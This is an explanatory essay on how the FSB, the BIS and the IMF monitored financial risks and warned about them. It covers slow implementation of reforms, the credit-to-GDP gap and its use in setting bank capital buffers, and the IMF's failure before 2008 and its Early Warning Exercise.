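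A small increase in haircuts can force large sales. With a haircut of 2%, a fund can hold $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 4%, the same $2 million supports only $50 million of bonds. The fund must find another $2 million or sell half its bonds, probably while other funds are selling too.

In 2015 the FSB issued 18 updated recommendations on these markets. Some set minimum haircuts for certain trades, which would limit borrowing in good times. Others asked each country to collect detailed data, so that the FSB could combine the figures and see risks building up across the world. Ten years later, one jurisdiction complied fully with the data recommendations, 14 complied partly and nine did not comply.

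The FSB and the BIS had finished the technical and governance work for a global data collection, and some countries had begun to send figures, so the international work was not causing the delay. Members blamed missing data, unsuitable computer systems and confidentiality laws. These difficulties are real, but they do not seem to be confined to countries with few resources. If only one jurisdiction complies fully, nearly all the major financial centres must also fall short.

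The gap is more serious now that hedge funds borrow heavily, often through repos, to trade government bonds. The data-sharing problems Wood reported in November 2026 concern the same markets. The FSB identified the need for better data early, and its members agreed, but most of them still have not supplied everything it asked for.

### The Quarles review

In 2025, concern about slow progress led South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, to request a review of how the FSB monitors implementation. In June the FSB announced that Quarles would lead it, and he promised "a balanced and independent review". Four senior officials joined him: the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank, the president of Germany's financial regulator, the general manager of the BIS and a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan.

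The group knew the subject well, but it was not very independent. Quarles had chaired the FSB when it published the 2021 money market fund proposals. The other four sat in the FSB's Plenary, and the Japanese member chaired the committee that monitored implementation, which was the work under review. Insiders could have been too lenient toward their own institution, but their October 2025 report is fairly blunt.

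The group planned first to describe what members had implemented, and then to examine the monitoring itself and recommend improvements. For the first stage it did no new monitoring and relied on reports that the FSB and other bodies had already published. It found that reforms of derivatives markets and many of the rules for the largest banks were largely complete. Non-bank reforms were patchier, and the group saw a "worrisome slowdown" across the whole programme. The FSB said the gaps left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

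The actual position may be worse than the report suggests, because much of the evidence is governments' own accounts of their progress. By 2022 every member had reported having a framework for overseeing risks across its financial system, but the group acknowledged that it had not looked into this further. In the same year, 22 members reported that they had finished strengthening their supervision of financial firms. Several banks failed in 2023, which the group took as a sign that the quality of supervision was still a problem.

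The FSB can check members' claims, for example through the peer reviews that its charter requires. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* lists non-bank finance as one of six priority areas that receive closer attention. Progress on securities financing was therefore slow in an area that the FSB was watching relatively closely, and its monitoring revealed the delay but did not end it.

The group also noticed that governments had most fully implemented the recommendations made just after the 2008 crisis. It suggested that memories of the crisis had motivated them, and that the pandemic later diverted regulators' attention. But older recommendations have also had more time, and governments may have done the easier things first. The group left out several of the newest recommendations because they lacked a track record, which reduces the timing problem but does not remove it.

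After the bank Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities began a major overhaul of their rules for dealing with failing banks. The group welcomed this but called it "far from ideal that jurisdictions must experience a major crisis to drive reform". It was writing about banks, but efforts to reform money market funds have also followed crises, with recommendations in 2012 after one run and proposals in 2021 after another.

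Kingdon's idea of a window of opportunity predicts this timing, but it explains less well why only seven jurisdictions had new or recalibrated tools nearly four years after March 2020. Central banks may have ended the run too quickly for it to become a political issue. Few voters lost money, so few politicians had a reason to push for new rules. If so, a successful rescue can weaken the pressure to fix the problem that made it necessary.

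In its annual report of March 2026, the FSB (2026) said the next phase would look for the root causes of the slowdown and for better ways to promote implementation. The FSB describes the second report, published in October, as being about how policy development can improve implementation. That puts some of the responsibility on the people who write recommendations, as well as on the governments that are slow to follow them.

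### Why some recommendations spread and others stall

Knaack (2023), in *Global Financial Networked Governance*, argues that the progress of international financial reforms depends on who has to act. He followed three sets of reforms from international negotiations to national rules: the Basel III standards for banks, the derivatives reforms, and the effort to stop governments having to rescue banks that are "too big to fail". In his account, regulators are inclined to comply because they care about their reputation among their peers. Reforms go ahead and are consistent across countries when regulators can make the rules themselves, but tend to stall when they depend on legislators, who are outside the regulators' network and have other concerns.

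The history of money market funds gives Knaack's argument some support, though he did not study non-bank finance. After the 2012 recommendations, the American securities regulator changed its rules in 2014 without a new law, while the European Union had to legislate, which it did in 2017. The American regulator acted again in 2023, but Britain's was still waiting for legislation in 2026. Regulators acting alone also usually cannot change the confidentiality laws that restrict data on securities financing.

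Other evidence fits Knaack's argument less well. American regulators did not need a new law to adopt the last part of Basel III, but the rules they proposed in 2023 met strong public opposition, and by October 2025 the regulators had announced no new timetable. Derivatives reform required new legislation in many countries, yet the jurisdictions with the great majority of the market have completed most of it. They finished long after the original 2012 deadline, and legal barriers still prevent regulators from sharing some of the data. Knaack's argument may therefore explain delay better than final outcomes.

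Members themselves gave different reasons for not yet adopting the remaining recommendations on securities financing, including minimum haircuts. Some said the costs exceeded the benefits because their domestic markets were small or had unusual features. Others worried about putting their firms at a disadvantage, since several jurisdictions had postponed the minimum haircuts for years. Basel III, which contains related rules for banks, also caused part of the delay.

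Few governments would report that their banks had lobbied against a rule, because they want to give respectable reasons. Still, the cost argument makes sense for a single country. A country with a small repo market pays the full cost of a new reporting system, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners, who get a clearer view of global risks. If every country reasons this way, none of them gets that view. The argument is weaker for large financial centres, where a crisis would do a lot of damage at home.

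The worry about others' delay suggests that reputation has limited power. An official from a country that has not adopted a rule may feel some embarrassment at the next meeting if almost every other member has, as with the valuation of money market funds, but has no reason to if only one member in 24 complies fully. Concern for reputation could therefore help a popular reform spread while doing little for one that most members have put off. Large countries that adopted such a reform early could change what counts as normal.

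Adoption of the FSB's July 2025 recommendations on borrowing by non-banks will be harder to track, because they let each authority select and design the measures that suit its own market. Quarles's group accepted that this flexibility was intentional, but warned that it would make monitoring particularly difficult. Flexible wording helps 24 jurisdictions with different markets and laws agree on a text, but it also allows a government that changes very little to report that it has complied.

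## The Bank for International Settlements and its credit warnings before 2008

In the years before 2008, economists at the Bank for International Settlements advised central bankers, many of whom rejected the advice. The economists' research shaped an international rule on bank capital only after the crisis. The FSB usually meets resistance at a later stage, when its members fall behind in carrying out recommendations they have already agreed on.

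The BIS, founded in 1930 and based in Basel, is a bank for central banks, which also own it. According to its *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), the BIS held $336 billion of official foreign currency reserves in March 2007, about 6% of the world's total, and made a profit of $969 million that year. It also brings central bankers and supervisors together and publishes economic research.

The BIS's profits probably gave its economists some freedom, since it did not need to ask governments for a research budget. Its publishing conventions helped too. Its working papers commit only their authors, and even the overview of its annual report carried a disclaimer that the views might differ from those of member central banks. BIS economists could therefore be much blunter than the FSB, whose warnings need the consent of its whole Plenary. But a central banker could treat the result as one economist's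 opinion. William White, formerly a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, headed the BIS's economics department from May 1995 to June 2008, according to INET's short biography, *William White*.

### Credit and asset prices rising together

*Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), by the BIS economist Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, who later became governor of Australia's central bank, set out the argument that the BIS became known for. They argued that rising asset prices make borrowers look safer and give them more collateral, so banks lend more. Borrowers spend some of the money on more assets, which pushes prices up again. When prices fall, the process reverses, and banks discover that many of their loans were bad.

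Borio and Lowe thought the danger came from rapid lending combined with rising share prices. Either may be harmless by itself. Looking for the combination also let them avoid the old argument about whether a given market is a bubble, which is very hard to settle while prices are still rising.

Most economists at the time expected low inflation to keep the financial system stable. Borio and Lowe agreed that it helped, but pointed out that dangerous booms could still develop while inflation was low. In Japan, consumer prices hardly rose between 1986 and 1988, while share prices nearly tripled between the end of 1985 and mid-1989. A central bank that responds only to inflation has no reason to raise interest rates in such a boom. Its success against inflation may even make the boom worse, because people who expect a stable economy are more willing to borrow and lend.

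To test the idea, they collected annual data for 34 countries from 1960 to 1999 and took the dates of 38 banking crises from earlier research. For each country and year, they calculated how far private credit, as a percentage of GDP, stood above its long-run trend, and called the difference the credit gap. A gap can come from one year of very fast lending or several years of moderately fast lending, so it captures risks that accumulate. They estimated each year's trend using data only up to that year, since an official in 1985 could not have known the figures for 1990.

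The credit gap was the best single indicator tested. With an alarm set at 4 percentage points, it signalled 79% of crises within a year and gave false alarms in about 18% of the periods without a crisis. Also requiring real share prices to be 40% above trend cut false alarms to below 5%, but it lowered the share of crises signalled to 42%. Extending the window from one year to three raised that share to 55%.

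Borio and Lowe would have preferred to use property prices, since property is the more common collateral for bank loans, but few countries had long enough records. They used share prices from two years earlier as a rough substitute, because property prices usually peak after share prices. Many of the crises they missed were in South-East Asia and Latin America, where property reportedly played a large role in the booms.

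Their follow-up paper, *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2002), added exchange rates to the indicators. In it, they acknowledged that they had not tested the indicators on any crisis outside the data used to choose the thresholds, a test that the next few years would provide.

### The argument at Jackson Hole

In August 2003 Borio and White presented the argument at the Federal Reserve's annual gathering of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The BIS published their paper as *Whither monetary and financial stability* (Borio and White, 2004). The paper's two main recommendations were that supervisors should make banks build up protective cushions in good times and let them draw these down in bad times, and that central banks should occasionally raise interest rates to restrain a credit boom, even if inflation looked low.

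The second proposal attracted most of the criticism recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2003). Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said that raising rates by 3 percentage points in 1994 had failed to stop a stock market boom, and that a rise of 10 points would stop any boom but also flatten the economy. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, blamed Japan's bubble on bad regulation and noted that a long depression had followed when the Bank of Japan deliberately burst it. Frederic Mishkin feared that talk of interest rates would distract from better supervision. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, was among the few who defended the paper, also citing Japan.

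Greenspan had a serious objection, which was that he doubted a modest rise in interest rates would do any good. He did not dispute that booms could be detected, and said the Fed had noticed that share prices were far above historical trends. Borio and White replied in their paper that slowing the economy a little was the purpose of the policy, because a worse slump might otherwise follow. They also admitted that a central bank could never prove afterwards that it had been right, and that the public would see the losses it caused but not the larger ones it had prevented.

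Housing came up only briefly. One participant, Pam Woodall, asked whether the case for raising rates in response to rising house prices was stronger than for share prices, since housing busts do more damage. Mark Gertler, the paper's official discussant, answered that house prices did not consistently forecast economic activity.

Borio also said that when BIS staff took their concerns to officials, supervisors accepted the diagnosis but said that central banks would have to act, while central bankers said it was a job for supervisors. The warning reached the right people but stalled because neither group thought it was responsible for the remedy.

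There were signs that the BIS had some limited influence. Borio and White mention that in November 2002 one of the Bank of England's reasons for not cutting rates was the risk of fuelling a housing boom. They do not claim credit for that decision, and officials in London could easily have worried about house prices on their own.

### What the BIS foresaw

After the crisis, journalists credited White with foreseeing it. Balzli and Schiessl (2009), in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, a profile for the German magazine Spiegel, said he had predicted it years before the American subprime mortgage market collapsed. *Canadian warns of economic bubble* (2010), another press profile, said White and a senior colleague had warned about speculative bubbles for more than a decade, particularly in areas such as American housing.

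The original texts support part of this. In 2003 Borio and White made several points that have held up well. They noted that low interest rates had pushed up house prices and household debt in several countries, and that households could be overextended if house prices weakened. They also explained why low inflation did not prove that conditions were safe, and proposed the kind of capital cushion that regulators later adopted.

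But they gave no date and said the timing was rather unpredictable. The claim about a decade of housing warnings also looks exaggerated. In July 2002 Borio and Lowe wrote that share prices had been particularly strong in the latest upswing, while property prices had mostly "remained more subdued". Housing seems to have become prominent in their case around 2003.

The annual report of 24 June 2007, the last before the crisis broke, lists four concerns in its overview: higher inflation, a deeper American slowdown, disruptive exchange rate movements, and asset markets "priced to perfection" that any shock might upset. It recommends tighter financial conditions, but its chapter on banks concludes that financial firms were "well placed to withstand the likely sources of strain over the near term". Within about seven weeks, banks were struggling to borrow from one another. The BIS had identified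 the vulnerability in credit markets but badly overestimated the banks' ability to absorb losses.

Newspapers picked out the BIS's gloomier passages, and Britain's Telegraph ran a story with the Great Depression in its headline. Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007), a blog post about that story, correctly identified the problem with such warnings when it predicted that other outlets would report it, "but not very prominently". AsiaNews' *Unstable economic growth puts China at great risk* (2007) did report it, in an article about China. More attention would hardly have helped by then, because lenders had already made the bad mortgages.

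The indicator had a mixed record. Borio and Drehmann (2009) tested it in *Assessing the risk of banking crises* on data from 2004 to 2008, using thresholds based on earlier years. The original version, which used credit and share prices, gave no warning of the crisis in any of the 18 industrial countries they examined. Share prices had peaked in the early 2000s and property prices only around 2006, so the two-year lag no longer worked.

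A version of the indicator that also included property prices did better. At its most sensitive setting, it signalled four of the seven crises that met a stricter definition, including the American one, but gave false alarms in about a third of the quiet periods. At its strictest setting, it signalled only the American crisis, and only when it used a ten-city house price index. The indicator covered only domestic credit and prices, and it missed the crises in Germany and the Netherlands, where banks had lost money on foreign assets.

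Borio and Drehmann added property prices after the crisis had started, so this was not a forecast. But Borio had already said at Jackson Hole that property would be more relevant than shares if the data existed, so it was not simply hindsight. In the United States, the credit gap alone had been above even the strict threshold of 6 points since about 2001. An official who relied on it would have had a warning, but six years early.

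### From research to a capital rule

The crisis made central bankers and supervisors much more receptive. In December 2010 the Basel Committee published Basel III, which included a countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities can require banks to hold this extra capital when credit is growing dangerously fast, and release it when losses arrive. The buffer resembles the cushion that Borio and White had proposed seven years earlier.

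The Committee chose the credit gap as a common starting point for setting the buffer. Drehmann (2014) traces the evidence for it back to Borio and Lowe, and Kauko and Tölö (2020) note that the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the European Union's financial system, recommends the same method. The calculation begins with a subtraction:

**gap = (private credit ÷ annual GDP × 100) − long-run trend**

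The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If R is the credit ratio in each quarter t and T is the trend, the filter finds the values of T that make this sum as small as possible:

**Σ(Rₜ − Tₜ)² + λ Σ[(Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ) − (Tₜ − Tₜ₋₁)]²**

The first part grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. The number λ (lambda) sets how much bending matters. If λ is zero, the trend copies the data, and if λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles. The Basel Committee uses 400,000 because it assumes credit cycles last about four times as long. The usual adjustment multiplies 1,600 by four to the fourth power, which gives 409,600. Authorities recalculate the trend each quarter using only the data available so far, as Borio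 and Lowe did.

The guide then turns the gap into a buffer, measured as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted so that riskier ones count for more). At a gap of 2 points or less, the buffer is zero. At 10 points or more, it is 2.5%. In between, it rises in a straight line:

**buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8**

Suppose private credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of its shareholders' money. National authorities can set a different figure, since the Committee meant the formula to inform their judgement rather than replace it.

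### Why most alarms are false

An indicator can catch most crises even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose crises occur in 5% of years, and an indicator signals 80% of them but gives false alarms in 20% of quiet years. In that case, 1,000 years of data from various countries would include 50 crises and 950 quiet years. The indicator would signal 40 of the crises and give 190 false alarms, so only 40 of its 230 alarms, about 17%, would be right.

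These numbers are close to the real ones. The credit gap signalled 79% of crises, with a false alarm rate of about 18%, and the 38 crises among 34 countries over three decades amount to a crisis in roughly 4% of country-years. Crises are so rare that even a small error rate in quiet years produces more false alarms than there are crises.

Borio and Lowe's best indicator for industrial countries misclassified only one observation in 28, yet they warned in a footnote that about 60% of its alarms were false. Borio and Drehmann were less careful in 2009. They divided the false alarm rate by the share of crises signalled, got ratios of 6% to 14%, and wrote that one to three signals in every 20 were wrong. That would follow only if crises were as common as quiet periods.

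An alarm that is right 17% of the time is still useful, because in the example a crisis follows only about 1.3% of the years without an alarm (10 out of 770). With 190 false alarms for every 40 correct ones, acting on the signal is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a correct alarm is at least 4.75 times the harm of acting on a false one.

This may help explain why the research had more influence on capital rules than on interest rates. Raising rates by mistake can put people out of work across a whole economy. Making banks hold somewhat more capital than necessary probably does much less harm, since it makes some loans more expensive. Borio and Lowe suggested in 2002 that supervisors might be able to act on weaker evidence than central banks, partly because supervisors would face less criticism for mistakes.

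### Objections to the gap

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, then economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 2011 that the gap was unreliable in real time. They found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revisions came from the trend, because a few more years of data can change the filter's estimate of it. An authority might therefore raise the buffer in response to a boom that no longer appears in the revised data.

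The BIS replies that the buffer needs a good predictor of crises rather than an accurate measure of how much credit a country ought to have. For each year, Borio and Lowe used only the data up to that year, so their results already include the errors an official would have made at the time. Drehmann adds that later research confirmed that the gap is useful across many countries and a long period. This answers the statistical complaint well, but officials still have to defend a decision in public after the figure behind it has changed.

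The choice of filter is harder to defend. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best value of λ was much lower than earlier research had suggested. Their result did not depend on the 2008 crisis. A lower value lets the trend adapt faster, so a boom from ten years ago has less effect on today's gap. The American econometrician James Hamilton argued against using the filter at all, because it can create patterns that are not in the data. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the BIS replied in 2018 that none of the alternatives they tested was clearly better at predicting crises.

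A long boom pulls the very smooth trend upwards, and when borrowers pay down their debts after a crisis, the ratio can stay below the trend for years. New lending could then grow quite fast without producing a positive gap. The gap can also rise simply because GDP falls. If credit is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by 5%, the ratio rises to about 158% without any new borrowing. With the trend still at 150%, the formula would recommend a buffer of about 1.8% in the middle of a recession. Giese, Andersen and colleagues examined such shortcomings and suggested other indicators to use alongside the gap.

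In poorer countries, credit may grow faster than GDP because people are getting bank accounts and mortgages for the first time. The filter cannot distinguish this from reckless lending, and a short run of data makes the trend even less certain. In early BIS work, Borio and Lowe found that similar thresholds worked in industrial and emerging economies, which is somewhat reassuring. But they left out countries with a GDP per person below $4,000 and those with very small banking systems, so their evidence is of little use for judging the places where the problem is likely to be worst.

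By 2025 regulators were still calculating the credit-to-GDP gap, but many gave it a limited role in setting the countercyclical capital buffer. European Union law requires national authorities to calculate a guide rate from the gap every quarter, but lets them choose a different rate. The Federal Reserve had never set its buffer above zero. The Bank of England kept its buffer at 2%, although Britain's gap was negative and the formula gave a rate of zero.

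Britain's rate reflects an approach that spread after the pandemic, known as a positive neutral buffer. Authorities ask banks to hold some releasable capital even when there is no sign of a credit boom. In March 2020 many countries had little or no buffer to release, because the pandemic was not a credit problem and no credit indicator could have signalled it. Holding the extra capital costs banks money even in calm years, but these regulators evidently prefer that to waiting for a warning.

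## The IMF's missed crisis and the Early Warning Exercise

Economists at the BIS saw some of the danger before 2008 but could not persuade central bankers to act on it. The IMF advised nearly every government in the world and mostly reassured them. It lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign debts, and it can require them to change their policies in return. A country that doesn't need a loan is free to ignore its advice, as the United States and Britain were before the crisis.

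The IMF calls its monitoring "surveillance". Its economists review each member's economy, usually every year, and publish global reports, including the *World Economic Outlook*, which contains the main forecasts, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and markets. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), which audits the IMF's work, examined surveillance from 2004 until the crisis began in mid-2007 and concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings.

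### Reassurance before the crisis

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office asked whether IMF staff had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, and what they had told member countries about them. It did not expect the IMF to have predicted the crisis or its date. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed IMF staff, government officials, and people from private financial firms and other international organisations. They discarded unusual views that no other evidence supported. They acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight, and some risks must look more obvious in their account than they did in 2005.

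Still, the IMF messages they collected were very optimistic. In April 2004 the IMF called the world outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2007, after trouble in American subprime mortgages had surfaced, it forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had fallen since the previous September. That August its managers still considered the outlook "very favorable".

The stability report had mentioned many of the relevant risks, including complex financial products and complacent investors. But it described them in general terms, without estimating how much damage they could do, and said the system as a whole was sound. The IMF's most prominent warnings were about a sudden fall in the dollar, which did not happen.

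The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF, in its reviews of the United States, had praised the light regulation that later contributed to the crisis. The IMF had also urged other countries to follow the American and British approach. For example, it told Canada that Canada's conservative banks earned much less on their assets than American banks did.

American officials repeatedly refused to let the IMF carry out a full assessment of their financial system between 2004 and 2007. An assessment might have uncovered some of the problems, but the IMF's work in Britain gives reason for doubt. In a 2006 update to their assessment of Britain, IMF staff noted that banks relied more on funding from financial markets and that subprime lending was growing, yet they called the banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". In August 2010 the IMF proposed making these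 assessments mandatory for members with systemically important financial sectors, according to its *Policy Papers* page. Mandatory assessments give the IMF's economists access to a country's financial system, but the economists can still be too optimistic about it, as they were in Britain.

Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In its 2007 review, the IMF noted this growth but did not treat it as an urgent weakness, and described the country's prospects as "enviable". A member of the IMF's Executive Board said Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left the country without a mission chief, the official who leads its reviews, for about six months.

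In August 2005, two years after Borio and White spoke at Jackson Hole, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told the same gathering that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to a crisis. He described how a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its research plans or the message of its main reports. Some staff told the evaluators that colleagues had thought the danger too unlikely. Others thought departments resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial matters.

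The IMF did better with emerging markets. After a series of crises in the 1990s, it began a regular Vulnerability Exercise in 2001 to rate these countries' weaknesses. Using data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme. It missed none of them, but to judge its accuracy one would also need to know how many countries got such a rating and never needed help.

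Some senior staff and Board members suggested including rich countries as early as 2003–04. The IMF did not do so until 2009, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments. When staff applied the new method to data from 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as being at high risk of a financial crisis. Staff designed the method after the crisis, so this was not a fair test, but it suggests that useful data had been available.

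### Why the staff missed it

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed much of the failure to foresee the crisis on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its shared assumptions unexamined. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would largely discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. They were also reluctant to challenge American and British officials, who had better data and many well-qualified economists.

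The IMF's departments shared little information with each other. The stability report had described some of the risks in American finance, but the people reviewing the American economy did not take them up. In a separate survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments responsible for individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. In an earlier account of the crisis, the IMF (2009) had itself blamed "fragmented surveillance in silos of expertise" and a failure to engage the world's key decision-makers.

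Staff also had little reason to dissent. Several senior people said strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for sharing a consensus that turned out to be wrong. In October 2009 one department surveyed its staff, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office published some of the answers. Just under half of the economists felt others listened to their ideas. One complained the IMF had "no courage to take on countries, especially G7".

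Pressure from large members is harder to assess. Staff working on the United States reported no open pressure to change their message, but officials in some other large, rich countries did press for softer wording. One staff member said the final meetings were "really just negotiation sessions on language". The evaluators concluded that political interference was not a major cause of the failure, with the possible exception of self-censorship. The documents cannot show whether staff censored themselves, because an economist who admired American regulation might have written the same report as one who was afraid to criticise it.

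Some evidence suggests that the IMF treated members unequally. The unit that covered both Britain and Ireland raised concerns about Ireland that it did not raise about Britain, where similar risks were building up. In an earlier survey, 86% of respondents from large emerging markets said surveillance served the interests of the IMF's largest shareholders.

In their published reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) objected that they had cited many of the weaknesses in Britain and the United States but misjudged how important they were to the whole system. The correction is fair, though in making it staff conceded the main point. The evaluators thought missing data was not a core reason for the failure, partly because staff had estimated in April 2008, without access to any new figures, that losses could reach $1 trillion. But according to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2011), many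 Executive Board members thought missing data had hampered the IMF, and some blamed supervisors who would not share figures on the largest institutions. Better figures would probably have helped only if the people reading them had been willing to doubt that the banks were safe.

### How the Early Warning Exercise works

In late 2008 the G20's finance ministers asked the IMF to develop an Early Warning Exercise with the body that soon became the FSB. The two ran a trial in spring 2009 and have since presented the exercise to ministers twice a year, at the IMF's spring and annual meetings. The IMF factsheet *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) describes much the same arrangement.

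The exercise concentrates on tail risks. If a danger is likely enough to affect policy now, the IMF's main forecasts should already cover it.

In an outline of its methods, the IMF (2010) states that the exercise is meant to prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict when they will occur. The timing of shocks is hard to predict, and the advice is often the same whenever they come. A bank that depends on nervous lenders needs safer funding whether they withdraw next month or in three years. Publishing a believable date would also make it wrong, because investors would sell before it arrived.

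Some of the raw material comes from the Vulnerability Exercise, which the evaluation office's consultant David Robinson explains in detail. Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, describes how staff rated 49 emerging markets on 28 measures, such as public debt. For each measure they looked at past crises and chose the warning threshold that gave the lowest total when they added the percentage of crises missed to the percentage of false alarms. The threshold for the current account deficit, for example, was 2.5% of GDP. A country scored 1 if it was past the threshold and 0 if not. Staff then gave more weight to the measures that had worked better:

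**weight = 100 − (% of crises missed + % of false alarms)**

A measure that missed 30% of crises and gave false alarms in 20% of calm years would get a weight of 50. One that missed 40% and gave false alarms in 35% would get a weight of 25. Staff scaled the weights to add up to 1, so if these were the only two measures, the first would count for two-thirds of the rating and the second for one-third.

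Because crises are rare, adding the two percentages gives a missed crisis much more weight than a false alarm. If the data contain 50 crises and 950 calm years, one missed crisis adds 2 percentage points to the total, while one false alarm adds only about 0.1. Under this formula, avoiding one miss therefore justifies up to 19 false alarms. That weighting may be sensible, but it is a judgement about how harmful each error is, and a minister who saw only the final rating would not know that anyone had made it.

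Staff used a different method for 33 rich countries. Several models produced red, orange or green flags for areas such as banks, property prices and government debt. A country got a high rating if its number of flags was at least one standard deviation above the group's average. Robinson points out that this makes the rating relative. If every country gained the same number of flags, no rating would change, which is a weakness in a system for spotting global crises.

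The economists responsible for each country had the final say on its rating. In summer 2013 they kept the model's rating for about two-thirds of the 145 countries covered, and for the rest they raised it as often as they lowered it. They were not lenient on average, but the average does not show how they treated the largest members.

IMF economists have continued to revise the models. Basu, Chamon and Crowe (2017) described separate models for financial crises, government debt crises and collapses in growth, and the IMF's *How to Assess Country Risk* (2021) explains a version of the Vulnerability Exercise that uses machine learning.

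The ratings are only one input to the Early Warning Exercise. At the time of Robinson's study, an Early Warning Group drawn from several IMF departments also talked to investors, visited financial centres and held a conference call with leading academics. It drew up a list of possible topics, and the final selection followed consultation with the IMF's first deputy managing director, its second-in-command. For each topic, staff worked out how several problems might combine and spread between countries. In a blog post about the exercise, the IMF said a warning should describe a serious but plausible scenario, explain the consequences of doing nothing and lead to specific policy advice. Officials had complained to the evaluation office that the IMF's earlier warnings were a "laundry list" with no priorities.

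The first deputy managing director then presented the results to the International Monetary and Financial Committee, a group of finance ministers and central bank governors who advise the IMF. The chair of the FSB's vulnerabilities committee gave a separate presentation. Each minister or governor could bring only one other person, but guests and staff brought the attendance to about 80. Nobody took formal minutes, and only the lead speakers received documents in advance.

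### What officials did with the warnings

Robinson interviewed national officials, Board members and IMF staff. Ministers were keen to attend, and most of those he spoke to valued the chance to hear colleagues' views more than the warnings. Very few officials could name a policy the exercise had influenced. One central bank governor had asked staff to look into a risk discussed at the meeting, and one finance minister had used an idea from it in a speech. IMF staff believed that some policymakers had changed their minds about particular risks. That may be true, but the staff were judging their own work.

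Follow-up was weak partly because ministers often told their own officials little about what they had heard. Some countries share a seat on the committee, and the minister who attended did not always brief the others. Many senior IMF staff did not know what was in the presentations either. A warning could therefore reach a finance minister without reaching the people who would have to draft a new rule.

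Robinson was also unhappy with the division of labour between the two institutions. The IMF covered economies and government debt, while the FSB covered financial regulation. He found their presentations consistent but not integrated. The IMF tended to discuss unlikely dangers, and the FSB more probable ones, especially those related to its unfinished reforms. For a few years they agreed on a joint list of key risks, but they dropped it in 2012, partly because it took so much work.

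Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for studying how the two subjects affect each other. For example, a new rule might make banks safer but also less willing to trade bonds, so that bond prices fall further when a government gets into difficulty. Economists who study only government debt, or regulators who don't study it, could miss this connection. The 2008 crisis developed partly through connections like these. Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because the IMF has very limited access to the data on large banks that authorities collect under the FSB.

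The best-documented warning from the exercise concerns events in 2013. The US Federal Reserve had been buying bonds on a huge scale to keep interest rates low, and investors seeking higher returns had put money into emerging markets. Early that year the Early Warning Group began to worry about what would happen when the purchases slowed. Other IMF economists thought the effect would be good for everyone, since the purchases would slow only if the American economy was recovering.

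In April the IMF wrote in the *World Economic Outlook* that any rise in the extra interest emerging markets paid would probably be limited and temporary, but in the closed session it told ministers to prepare for volatility and recommended ways to reduce the risk. On 22 May Ben Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke to Congress about the purchases, and interest rates in emerging markets rose by much more than standard models had predicted.

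The Early Warning Group was right, and it had persisted despite a reasonable argument from its colleagues. But it gave governments only about a month to prepare, and the IMF's clearest warning was in the one presentation that most officials could not see. This is also only one case, and Robinson did not publish a list of the exercise's other warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how many were about events that never happened.

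The IMF's culture had changed less than its procedures. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 20% of staff in the more junior professional grades agreed that employees could challenge the traditional way of doing things, compared with 58% of the most senior staff surveyed. Yet more than half of the junior staff felt encouraged to find better ways of working. One explanation Robinson heard was that the IMF welcomed new work as long as it supported existing positions. In 2013 the IMF set up a Tail Risk Group of junior staff to look for dangers others had missed. In February of that year, the group flagged the American bond purchases as one of 19 risks.

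### Confidential and public warnings

The main argument for secrecy is that a public warning can cause the harm it describes. If the IMF announced that a country's banks might soon run out of funding, their lenders would have good reason to withdraw their money that day. Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of France's central bank, raised this problem in Istanbul in 2009, when the IMF first presented the full exercise. GlobalCapital reported that the IMF official leading the work agreed it was a real concern. The IMF also wants ministers to speak freely, and it worries that the public would mistake an unlikely scenario for its forecast.

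Public warnings can also draw political criticism. In April 2008, when the IMF published its estimate of up to $1 trillion in losses, senior officials in some rich countries called it alarmist. Stephen Cecchetti, then chief economic adviser at the BIS, doubted that governments would act on warnings anyway, because acting would mean stopping people from getting rich or buying homes. If he was right, publishing warnings would draw criticism of the IMF but prompt little action.

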